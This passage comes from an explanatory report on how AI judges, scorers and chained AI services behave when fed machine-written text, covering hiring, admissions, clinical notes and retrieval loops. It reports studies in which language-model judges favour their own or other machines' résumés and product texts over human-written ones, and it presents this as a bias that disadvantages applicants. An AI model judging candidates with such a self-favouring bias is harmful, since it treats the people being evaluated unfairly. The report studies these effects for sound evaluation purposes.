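Both measures, though, come from reviewers who read the prose. If reviewers recognised and disliked a chatbot's style, heavily rewritten papers would get worse verdicts even when the research was sound. Complexity may also show how much of a paper the model rewrote, and authors with weaker results may have relied on the model more. The study cannot separate these explanations, and the team says it does not establish cause. Under either explanation, a program that scores papers by their prose and rewards complexity would favour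 the LLM-assisted papers that reviewers liked least.

The number of papers to screen is growing too. Authors who adopted language models posted 36% to 60% more preprints than similar authors who didn't, depending on the archive. Kusumegi and colleagues expect editors to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which would disadvantage the newcomers whom language models help most.

### Cover letters

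Hiring offers a better test of the effort argument because researchers can observe both the effort and the later result. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses internal data from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers reply with a price and a written proposal. The sample covers about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023 the site added a tool that writes a proposal in one click, and employers could not see who had used it.

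To measure tailoring, they had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick answer nine questions about each proposal, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job. The questions about the specific job counted double, and a proposal that a worker had nearly copied from an earlier one got zero on those. The total, which runs from 0 to 18, is itself an automated score, so one can check whether it predicts what an employer wants to know.

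| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average tailoring score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut worth as much to a worker as one standard deviation of tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result per point of tailoring, among hired workers | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation above the average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as asking for about $26 less. Employers had good reason to prefer such proposals, since the same difference in score went with a chance of a five-star result about 5 percentage points higher. In the later period, the score did not predict the result. That estimate is based on only 1,659 hired workers, but the sample is large enough to rule out a link as strong as the earlier one.

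Other results in the data also support effort as the reason. Before ChatGPT, when a worker spent longer than usual on a proposal, it scored higher. For workers who used the site's tool, proposals that took longer scored lower, perhaps because some workers edited the model's text and others did not. Time spent, which employers cannot see, still predicted a good result in 2024 about as well as before. Employers had also clearly valued the job-specific questions but placed no detectable value on those about grammar, tone and experience.

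The scores in the table spread out more in the later period. Employers could still tell proposals apart despite the generator, but the differences meant less. A scorer's developers might therefore see a healthy range of scores and miss the problem.

The change also affected workers who wrote their own proposals. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications on the same site from eight months around the tool's launch. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words the letter shared with the job description. The correlation between tailoring and a callback (a private message from the employer) fell by 52%, both for letters written with the tool and for those written without it. It fell more among employers with recent hiring experience. Employers began to rely more on a worker's record on the site, and its correlation with callbacks rose by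 22%.

Cui and colleagues found that the tool helped weak letter writers most, which narrowed the gap between them and skilled writers. Most workers submitted the tool's draft with little or no change, but one standard deviation more editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point increase in the offer rate, or about two-thirds of the average rate. This may be partly because workers edit more when a job suits them.

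The effect on who gets hired is less certain. Galdin and Silbert used their pre-ChatGPT data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. The most able fifth of workers got 19% fewer jobs, and the least able fifth got 14% more. In the simulation, able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers can compare only prices and records. Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, job completion or wages in the months after the launch. The two results are compatible, since total hiring can stay the same while different people get the jobs, but the simulation describes an extreme case whose outcome nobody has observed.

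Studies outside the platform found milder effects. In experiments described by Columbia Business School, generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones by 4% to 9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standard sections that had little influence on recruiters. According to a draft of the study by Abbas Nejad and co-authors, the letters had fewer grammatical errors but were harder to read because the models chose longer words. When recruiters learned that applicants might be using a model, they valued good human-written letters more.

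### Admissions essays

University staff have responded in a similar way. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, analysed 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. The programme forbids AI-written essays but does not run a detector. The researchers ran GPTZero, which flagged almost no essays written before ChatGPT's release. In 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that it classed as mainly machine-written.

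The team also built an automated quality score. A language model marked each essay on seven dimensions, including grammar, clarity and leadership, and the team weighted the marks to match the ratings of five admissions officers as closely as possible. The combined scores correlated with the officers' ratings at 0.70. By this measure, essays improved sharply after ChatGPT's release, more in grammar, style and clarity than in substance.

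Even so, the programme admitted applicants with flagged essays less often than similar applicants without them. After the researchers adjusted for about 400 measures, including test scores, transcripts and recommendation letters, each flagged essay was associated with a 1.5 percentage point lower chance of admission. The difference grew to 2.6 points when they also adjusted for essay quality, because flagged essays were better on average, which should have improved applicants' chances. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.3 flagged essays on average, so their chance of admission was typically about 3.5 to 6 points lower. The estimates cover 2023 and 2024, and unrecorded differences between applicants could still explain part of the gap.

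An experiment suggests why this happened. The five officers each read up to 100 essays, half of them probably machine-written, and rated both their quality and how likely a machine was to have written them. Their suspicions were more accurate than chance, with an AUROC of 0.70. After adjustment for the automated score and the applicant's background, each step up the six-step suspicion scale was associated with a quality rating about 0.11 lower, while a one-point rise in the automated score was associated with a rating about 1.0 higher. GPTZero's classification made no detectable difference to the quality ratings once the researchers accounted for suspicion. Officers seem to mark down essays they believe a machine wrote, including some that people wrote, since GPTZero classified about a third of the essays on the suspicious side of the scale as human-written.

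An automated scorer trained on human ratings from before ChatGPT may reward polish that no longer means much. One trained on recent ratings may learn the officers' dislike of a certain style and apply it to applicants who naturally write that way.

### AI judges and résumés

Isley and colleagues' automated score came from an AI judge, a general-purpose language model that developers instruct to mark or compare texts. Unlike ETS with e-rater, the developers do not choose a list of features, and a capable judge can respond to the argument as well as the punctuation. But the text may come from the same model as the judge or a similar one, and an AI judge may favour such text, a tendency researchers call self-preference. The judge can therefore be unfair even if nobody makes a signal easier to produce, because the error comes from the similarity between judge and author.

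Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, measured whether a model favors its own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest, which they left unchanged. Length limits kept the new summaries close in length to the human ones. The same model then compared the two versions, presented in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

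The team defines the bias as the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own text minus the share in which it picks the other. A bias of 82%, for example, means the judge picked its own summary 91 times out of 100. By this raw measure, eight of the nine models favoured their own text over the human version, by 26% to 98%.

A model might simply write better summaries, so the team tried to remove the effect of quality. They fitted a regression to the choices with measures of length, word types, tone and overlap with the rest of the résumé. It gives a coefficient β for the advantage a summary has because the judge wrote it, and the bias is then:

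bias = e^β ÷ (1 + e^β) − 1 ÷ (1 + e^β)

With β at 2.3, this gives about 0.91 − 0.09, or 82%. After these controls, the five large models still had a bias of 67% to 82%. The bias was 28% for Mistral-7B, 12% for a three-billion-parameter Llama, and absent in the smallest Llama. Counts of word types are only a rough measure of quality, so the team also asked 18 people to compare samples of the summaries without knowing their source. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 usually chose their own version even where people preferred the human one. When the models polished the human summaries instead of writing new ones, the bias shrank but mostly remained.

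To estimate what this means for applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each round pooled five candidates' human-written résumés with the judge's versions of the same five, competing for four interview places. Candidates with the judge's version were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, and the difference was largest in sales and accounting. In a real pool, candidates would also differ in experience, so style would probably affect the outcome less.

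Telling the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text reduced Llama 3.3's bias from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61%. Adding the votes of two small models to GPT-4o's reduced its bias to 30%, but random votes would also reduce it. If the two extra voters voted at random, they would agree with each other half the time, confirming or overruling GPT-4o by chance, and the bias would fall to 41%. A drop in bias alone therefore doesn't show that the panel chooses better candidates.

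### The judge's own text or any machine's

Xu and colleagues' main test compares the judge model's own text with human text, so it cannot show whether the judge prefers its own writing or machine writing in general. Their comparisons between models suggest the second. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. After the team controlled for quality, DeepSeek's bias towards its own text was 12% against GPT-4o and 15.5% against Llama 3.3, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed little or no bias towards their own. When the team used human judgements as the standard of quality, none of these differences was statistically significant.

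Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias* (*PNAS*), tested how language models judge machine-written text in general. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films. Five language models wrote a version of each, and the same five models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to cite in a literature review or which film to buy. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, made the same choices without knowing which version a model had written. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine version.

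| Item | Author of machine version | People | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The AI judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions 53 percentage points more often than people did. The gap was 17 points for its abstracts and 12 for its film summaries, and there was no gap for GPT-3.5's film summaries. Laurito and colleagues count only the excess over the human rate as bias, which is reasonable, but six people per set of items make a weak baseline, as they acknowledge. The film results are also harder to interpret because the models wrote from the title and year alone, so their summaries could differ from the human ones in content as well as style.

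Because the same five models wrote and judged, the results also show whether each preferred its own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the full set of results from the team's public data, 21,828 valid choices, and split each pairing's result into parts:

share choosing machine text = average + author effect + judge effect + γ

The author effect measures how appealing one generator's text is to every judge, and the judge effect measures how much one judge likes machine text in general. The last term, γ, applies only when the judge and the author are the same model, and it measures the advantage a model gives its own text. For products, judges chose their own model's text in 78.8% of cases and other models' text in 77.5%, so γ is 1.3 points. Across all three sets it was 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The test had a 97% chance of detecting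 an advantage of 5 points, so a large one is very unlikely for these models. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions in 77% to 95% of cases.

Żatuchin discloses a conflict of interest in the re-analysis, as he runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The calculation uses public data that others can check, but it covers only five models from 2024 or earlier. The judges' shared preferences resemble the source bias of retrievers.

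Some evidence suggests a narrower preference, for text by the same model or a related one. Żatuchin applied the same test to data from Tan and colleagues, who had four models answer questions using one retrieved passage and one machine-written one. On average, the models favoured their own passages by about 15 points more than the others', though Llama 2 7B preferred those by the larger Llama 2 13B. Overall, passages by a related model had nearly the same advantage as a model's own. A model's own passage also repeats what the model would have answered without it, so agreement could explain the result as easily as style. Żatuchin also cites Awuni and colleagues, who found that judges raised the scores of models from their own family by 3 to 8 points.

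If an employer screens applications with a model that gives higher scores to its own text, applicants who guess which model it is would have an advantage. If models also favor each other's text, applicants could use any strong chatbot, and those who write their own applications would be at a disadvantage.

### Telling a biased judge from better writing

A judge that usually picks machine text may be right, since people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to the human originals. A judge is biased if its mistakes favor one kind of text. If experts compare 200 pairs of texts without knowing who wrote them, they might find the human text better in 100 pairs and the machine text better in the other 100. A judge that gets 15 wrong in each group is unreliable but not biased. A judge that gets 40 wrong when the human text is better and only 5 wrong when the machine text is better is biased, and it picks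 machine text in 135 of the 200 pairs. If the experts had found the machine text better in 135 pairs, a judge that made no mistakes would pick it just as often.

This test depends on the experts judging machine-written work fairly. The admissions officers marked down essays they suspected a machine had written. Other experts who recognise a chatbot's style may do the same, which would make an accurate judge look biased towards machines. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. Żatuchin cites work by Chen, Wei and colleagues, who found that most of the self-preference of strong judges on such tasks was justified, because the judges' own answers were correct. Real outcomes, where they exist, also avoid it. Galdin and Silbert could compare a tailoring score with whether the worker finished the job well, which does not depend on anyone's taste in prose.

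Where neither exists, one can vary the style and keep the content. Chen and colleagues rewrote both answers in the same style and found that self-preference fell by a third to a half. That part was a response to style. The rest could come from better content or from a bias that the rewriting did not remove. The method is hard to apply to human prose, because the rewriting turns it into machine text.

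The order of the texts can also hide a judge's preference for machine text. Suppose a judge picks the first text 80% of the time whatever it contains, and picks the machine text in 90% of the remaining cases. If each pair is shown in both orders, it chooses machine text in 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%, or 58%, of all cases, and looks nearly neutral. Żatuchin found that order decided the choice for between 8% and 84% of items, depending on the judge and the text, with a median of 40%. Removing those items changed individual results by up to 42 points. Evaluators can count only the pairs where the judge picks the same text in both orders, and report how many pairs that leaves.

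## Chains of AI services

Retrievers, filters and scorers are often links in a chain of AI services, and testing each one separately does not show whether the whole chain works.

### The condition for joining two services

Two services are compatible if the first service's outputs, on the inputs it will receive in use, fall within the range of inputs on which the second was validated. Otherwise, the second service's test results do not apply inside the chain.

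Suppose a phone company uses one model to summarise calls and a classifier to route each summary to a department. On recorded calls, the summariser gets the customer's main problem right 95% of the time. On messages that customers wrote themselves, the classifier picks the right department 95% of the time. Multiplying the two to get 90% for the chain assumes that the classifier handles summaries as well as it handles customers' messages, which neither test measured. If the classifier picks the right department for only 80% of the accurate summaries, and a wrong summary always leads to the wrong department, the chain is right 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of the time, even though each service scored 95% on its own test.

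The search agents whose keyword queries suited BM25 but not a dense retriever are a measured example of a bad join. The condition must also hold after every update, because a supplier that improves the summariser changes the classifier's inputs, even if the classifier and its test set stay the same. The condition covers only the second service's work, so a factual error in a summary can still pass through a sound join.

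When a classifier works poorly on a summariser's output, the obvious fix is to retrain it on summaries. This often helps, but improving the summariser still won't necessarily improve the chain's overall performance.

### When a better upstream model makes the system worse

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call an update a self-defeating improvement when it lowers an upstream model's test error but raises a downstream model's error, even after the team retrains the downstream model on the new outputs. They studied systems in which different teams or cloud providers train the parts separately. Separate training is common in large systems, where the parts may run on incompatible software or need updates at very different intervals.

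They split the downstream model's error, beyond the lowest error that any model could achieve, into three parts:

excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error comes from depending on the first model's outputs, since even an ideal downstream model can't recover information they leave out. The downstream model adds approximation error when the type of model the team chose is too simple to use the outputs fully, and estimation error when it is trained on limited data.

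As an invented example, suppose the lowest possible error is 2% and the upstream, approximation and remaining errors add 3, 1 and 2 percentage points, for a total of 8%. An update to the upstream model cuts the upstream error to 2 points because the new outputs contain more of the relevant information. But the pattern in those outputs is more complicated, so the approximation error grows from 1 point to 4. The total error rises to 10% even though the upstream model has improved.

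Any of the three parts can grow. The upstream error grows if, for example, an image model gets better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same representation, which ruins a downstream model that identifies breeds. Wu and colleagues illustrate the second part with an upstream model that places each example on a plane and a downstream model that separates two classes with a straight line. Improving the upstream model moves the examples closer to their true positions, but the true boundary between the classes is a curve, so the straight line does worse. In their illustration of the third part, the downstream model can draw the right curve but has only six training examples to learn it from.

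A system with two upstream models can also get worse when one of them improves. Suppose one spam filter wrongly flags newsletters, which are 20% of all mail, and another wrongly flags receipts, which are 10%. A final component that blocks only what both filters flag makes no errors. A new version of the first filter then handles newsletters correctly but wrongly flags receipts, which cuts its error rate from 20% to 10%. The final component now blocks every receipt, and retraining it can't help, because both filters flag receipts just as they flag spam. Wu and colleagues call this added error the upstream compatibility error.

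Their experiment used a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and two others use its estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. Disparity is how far an object shifts sideways between the two images, and it is larger for nearer objects. The team trained one version of the distance model to minimise depth errors and another to minimise disparity errors. The second version had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 compared with 1.28. They retrained the detectors on each version's outputs. The table gives the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall.

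| Detector | Old distance model | Improved distance model | True distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained only on nearby people | 30.53 | 34.20 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained only on nearby people | 44.10 | 46.14 | 62.16 |

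The car detectors probably lost information they needed, because the improved model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. Its average score improved because of the nearby part of the scene, which mattered least to the detectors.

With the improved distance model, one pedestrian detector lost almost seven points. The other hardly changed in three dimensions but fell from 50.5 to 48.3 when scored on a view from above. This happened even though the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the improved model was better. Wu and colleagues attribute the results to distant pedestrians in the training set, whose outlines had become noisier and harder to learn from. When they trained the detectors only on nearby people, both did better with the improved distance model, but Point-RCNN's 34.20 only roughly matched the 34.42 it had scored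 with the old distance model and the full training set.

The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, so the one-point losses for cars may be partly chance, though the seven-point loss is harder to explain that way. Perfect distances would have raised every score by 16 points or more, so better upstream information can help.

### Model-written clinical notes

Medicine uses chains of AI services on a large scale. An AI scribe is a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. One American practice group used one to produce over 2.5 million notes in a year. Other programs then use the notes to summarise a hospital stay, assign billing codes or estimate a patient's risk. Most of the evidence on how well these later programs work comes from notes that people wrote.

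Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested language models on hospital records that contained model-written text. They used 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, a public collection that predates AI scribes. Seven models each read the notes from an admission and wrote the section of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. The researchers compared each model's section with the one a clinician had written.

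To imitate AI notes piling up in a chart, one experiment used the language model Qwen3.8-27B to summarize earlier notes, then inserted the summaries until they made up between 5% and 50% of the record. For comparison, the same places were filled with the same amount of text copied from human notes, or with standard boilerplate. Language models use long inputs unevenly, so this comparison is needed to separate the effect of AI-written notes from the effect of a longer record.

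The copied text and boilerplate had little effect, but the AI summaries made the downstream summaries worse. When a quarter of the record was AI-written, the text from all seven models shared fewer words with the clinician's version than when the record contained copied notes, by 0.66 to 1.13 percentage points of overlap. When half was AI-written, the main downstream model's summaries scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale of 1 to 5, than with copied snippets. The scores came from the same Qwen language model that had written the inserted notes. If it favoured its own style, the harm would have looked smaller than it was. The effect is modest, about half the normal variation between two runs on the same record.

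The harm came from what information the AI summaries included, not from their wording. When Qwen reworded the copied human notes but kept their content, the downstream summaries' word overlap changed by at most 0.07 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a quarter of the record AI-written, the downstream summaries contained about four more claims each, and the share that the clinician's version supported fell by 3.7 points. The share that contradicted it hardly changed, so most of the additions were things the clinician had left out, and some may have been true but unimportant. Models did no better or worse reading their own notes than reading another model's.

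The second experiment concerned excessive diagnoses. A scribe may record an unlikely condition as an open question when the doctor mentioned it only to reassure the patient, an error Liu and colleagues call a diagnostic overcall. For each admission, they chose a condition absent from the record and had a model add it to an existing note as a possibility, in cautious terms. They changed nothing else in the record.

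The main downstream model repeated the added condition in 24.6% of cases when that condition often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, and in 16.1% when it does not. Across five other models, the first rate ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% and the second from 2.5% to 23.9%. The models almost never changed a possible diagnosis to a confirmed one. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem, because a single extra phrase barely changes the score of a whole document.

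A clinician on the team checked 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from the altered records. The clinician judged only 14 of the added conditions to be real overcalls and most of the others to be reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 reached the downstream summary, and five of those seemed likely to cause unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample deliberately contained equal numbers of repeated and unrepeated conditions, so it shows how serious the errors can be but not how common they are.

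The downstream models arguably did nothing wrong, because they were instructed to write only from the notes and to leave every "possible" unchanged. The two strongest readers repeated the added conditions most often. Neither experiment measures how often real scribes write overcalls, since the team inserted every one.

### How scribes change the notes

Studies of AI scribes in clinical use show that the notes have changed. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 notes from annual check-ups in eastern Massachusetts. About a quarter came from visits with an AI scribe. The rest came from visits with a human scribe, visits in the same period with no scribe, and visits from the year before. The groups were similar in age, sex, race and average score on PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

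| Type of visit | Average note length (characters) | Low-mood and anxiety symptoms, rated from the note | Depression diagnosis, antidepressant or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 13,629 | 2.05 | 14% |
| Human scribe | 16,252 | 1.79 | 17% |
| No scribe, same period | 7,932 | 1.57 | 17% |
| No scribe, year before | 7,489 | 1.55 | 16% |

The third column comes from GPT-4o, which read each note and rated symptoms from 0 to 10 in six areas. It gave the AI-scribed notes the highest ratings in all six. Length alone can't explain this, because human scribes wrote longer notes that got lower ratings. The patients had described themselves on the questionnaire as equally well, so the AI notes either record symptoms that other notes omit or overstate them, but the study's data can't establish which.

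GPT-4o therefore scored apparently similar patients differently depending on who or what had written the note. The relation between the note and what happened next also changed. AI-scribed notes contained more symptoms, but fewer of those visits led to a diagnosis, a prescription or a referral. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, including earlier depression, the odds of any of these outcomes were 17% lower than for unscribed visits. A model trained on older notes to predict treatment from documented symptoms would predict the opposite. However, doctors who adopted scribes early may differ from those who did not, and the study had no data on individual doctors.

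The changes differ between settings. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues (2026) observed 535 consultations by 12 Dutch GPs before and after they began using a scribe. With the scribe, the treatment plan section was 57% longer, and the notes recorded 12% more signs but 20% fewer symptoms. Castro and colleagues rated the severity of psychiatric symptoms, while the Dutch team counted symptoms of every kind, so the two results don't conflict directly. But a program that counts symptoms would err in one direction in one clinic and perhaps in the other direction elsewhere. The Dutch notes also mixed human and machine text, because the GPs corrected nearly every draft and usually typed the physical examination themselves.

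Hospitals most fear the effect on risk models, such as alarms for sepsis or a patient's decline. Togunwa and Platt (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, argue that scribes could degrade these models without anyone noticing, but they found few studies of the question. Their main example, a widely used sepsis model that missed many cases at the University of Michigan's hospitals, failed for other reasons, as they acknowledge. The closest measurement comes from earlier work by Liu and others, who found that repetitive, bloated notes written by clinicians made trained prediction models less accurate.

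Researchers have found that AI scribes change notes, that a language model rates the changed notes differently, and that synthetic AI notes slightly worsen summaries. None of these studies measured a risk model's errors on notes from AI scribes. Some harm is plausible, but so is some benefit, since a scribe may record a warning sign that a busy doctor would have left out.

### A pricing loop on Amazon

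A model's summary of a patient's chart may be saved to that chart and become input to the next model. When outputs are reused this way, a small effect at each step can grow, and testing a single step can't show how much.

*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), by the biologist Michael Eisen, describes two sellers who each listed a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. When Eisen's lab first looked, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91, while used copies started at $35.54.

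Both sellers, profnath and bordeebook, used programs to set their prices. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just low enough to be the cheapest. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it needed a margin. Each rule makes sense when the other seller's price is ordinary.

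One round of the two rules multiplies both prices by the same number:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

After n rounds, a price is its starting value times 1.2684ⁿ, so it doubles in about three rounds, rises almost elevenfold in ten and about 1,250-fold in thirty. The prices in the post fit this formula exactly. The second price that Eisen could infer for profnath's copy, about $2.78 million, is $1,730,045.91 multiplied by 1.2684 twice. Starting from an ordinary price of about $135, bordeebook's copy would need 51 rounds to reach its peak of $23,698,655.93.

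On 19 April 2011, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. But the loop remained, and the price was back up to $237.19 by 23 April, according to *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011).

Eisen pointed out that the spiral needed only two sellers whose multipliers had a product above 1. With a product below 1, the same programs would have driven the price towards zero. If bordeebook had used a margin of 0.1% instead of 27%, for example, the product would have been 0.9993 and the price would have fallen slowly. A loop can also settle at a steady value above zero if it includes a fixed input from outside. If bordeebook had charged half of profnath's price plus $50, the price would have moved about halfway towards $100 in every round, wherever it started, because the $50 stays fixed and the rest of the rule shrinks any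 deviation. In general, a loop diverges when each pass enlarges a difference and settles when each pass shrinks it.

The same reasoning applies to an error that is copied from one summary to the next. In Liu and colleagues' test, a related overcall had a 24.6% chance of entering the next summary. If each summary goes back into the chart and is used as input for four later summaries, one overcall produces 4 × 0.246, or 0.98, new copies on average, so the number of copies stays roughly constant. With two later summaries the average is 0.49 and the error dies out, and with five it is 1.23 and the error spreads. These figures assume that every copy spreads at the same rate, which nobody has tested, since the experiment had only one round.

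### Text that passes through models repeatedly

No single multiplier describes a loop that carries text, but the outcomes are similar. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model paraphrases a sentence and then repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the text soon alternates between two groups of similar versions, so each new paraphrase resembles the one two steps earlier. This happens even though a sentence has a vast number of possible paraphrases. Alternating between different prompts or models disturbed the cycle only slightly. The loop settles into this cycle because the model keeps producing wordings that it assigns high probability.

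Content can still degrade after the style has settled. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) reports that when models repeatedly translated texts into another language and back, longer chains distorted the information more, as did chains that used more languages or several models. The distortion was smaller when the intermediate languages resembled the original or were common in the models' training data. Losses accumulate because a later step cannot restore facts that an earlier one dropped. If each rewrite kept 97% of the facts, an excellent result in a single-step test, twenty rewrites would keep about 54%.

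Such effects are the reason for testing whole chains. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) proposes giving a human-written text to the first model and each model's version to the next, then looking for biases too small to detect in a single step. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a story in a 50-step chain could stay the same for several steps and then change abruptly, so a team that stopped testing after a few unchanged steps might wrongly conclude that the text had settled. This finding about the story is preliminary and comes from a single chain.

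### Two models in conversation

In a conversation between two models, each model's reply becomes the other's next input. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. They ran the debates first with two copies of the same model and then with 17 pairs of different models, and computed an embedding for every reply.

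Two copies of a model began in much the same region as other pairs of copies but ended in a region typical of that model. The paper scores how separate these regions are, but the score is weak evidence because it would exceed 1 for any two groups of replies and equal 2 for two groups with identical positions. Half of the eight models scored below 2. Better evidence is that repeated runs returned to similar regions and that the pattern persisted without assigned sides.

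When two different models talked, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to itself. Some models shifted toward their partners more than others. On a scale from 0 (the model ended where it does when talking to itself) to 1 (it ended where its partner does when talking to itself), Claude Haiku averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku often does. The figure for GPT-4.1 nano is less reliable because the published list of pairs includes only one with that model, and its partner came from the same company.

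The debates did not generally become more extreme. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted towards neutral positions, whichever side they had started on, while Grok kept a strong position. Other conversations have moved steadily in one direction. Ko and Geiping describe tests by Anthropic in which two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely. Over 90% of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude to strings of symbols with a tiny vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's warmth, forming a feedback loop with a multiplier above 1. The escalation still levelled off, because there is a limit to how effusive a model's text can be.

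The inputs to a component that monitors such conversations change as the conversations go on. A filter may handle the first few turns well, because a person wrote the opening and the replies still resemble ordinary chat, but by the twentieth turn it may receive text of a kind that no validation set contains.

### Retrieval loops

Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. People publish some of those answers, and the chatbots may find them in later searches. Unlike model collapse, which happens through training, this loop does not change the model.

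In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated the loop with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A model answered a question ten times from real web pages. It then turned one of its answers into an article, which joined the sources for the next round. The questions included comparisons, such as which Twitch streamers are currently the best, and open-ended requests for advice.

By the end, 79.6% of the 1,528 simulations had collapsed. A comparison question had collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. Depending on the experiment, 2% to 7% of these questions began that way and 74% to 92% ended that way. Nothing similar happened without self-written articles. In the question about streamers, one streamer appeared in half of the answers at first and later in all of them, while others disappeared. Nine runs of that question ended with different sets of streamers,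 so the answer the loop settles on depends partly on chance and need not be the best one.

When one self-written article replaced one of the five to ten sources, 22.8% of comparison questions collapsed, compared with 28.7% when all the sources were self-written. The models cited their own articles at a rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human ones. Self-written articles also answered the question more directly, but an advantage of about 26 points remained after Druck and Smith adjusted for eight measures of quality. They can't say whether this advantage comes from the articles' style or from agreement, as an article that repeats a model's answer will naturally support that answer the next time.

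Questions were somewhat more resistant to collapse when their first answers were longer and named more things. Keeping the original pages in a searchable pool, instead of replacing them, lowered the collapse rate for comparison questions from 88% to 77%. The simulation added no new human-written pages, and adding them would probably slow the process further. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, the marketing firm behind the estimate that half of new articles are AI-written. They do not claim that collapse is already happening in real chatbots.

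Machine text can also crowd out human text across a whole collection. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) began with human-written documents and 200 questions from each of four test sets. In each of ten rounds, five language models answered the questions using documents found by a retriever, and their answers were added to the collection. On one set of trivia questions, the share with a correct answer in BM25's top five results at first rose from 62.5% to 82.0%. Over the following rounds, machine text rose above human text in the rankings, and that share fell by about a fifth on the two sets for which the paper reports averages. The accuracy of the models' final answers stayed about the same, so measuring only those answers would have missed the decline.

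Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, measured the crowding more directly. For each of 1,000 queries, they took ten web pages from Google and added up to 20 articles that a model had compiled from those pages. When two-thirds of the documents were machine-written, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, whether BM25 or a language model ranked them. Answer accuracy stayed between 68% and 71%. Source bias may partly explain why the articles were overrepresented in the top results, but they also contained keywords chosen to rank well and were correct more often than the original pages (67% compared with 52%). The rankers' preference was therefore partly justified, although the top results now largely repeated the same material.

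A second experiment had the opposite outcome. Generated articles with false names and figures again made up as much as two-thirds of the documents, but they took only 19% of BM25's top ten places and under 0.1% of the language model's. Each pass through the loop strengthens the influence of a kind of text if its share of the results is larger than its share of the collection, and weakens it if smaller. By that measure, the well-made copies would spread and the crude falsehoods would die out. Neither experiment tested fluent, useful pages with a few subtle errors, which lie between the two.

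## Testing and adapting components for machine-made inputs

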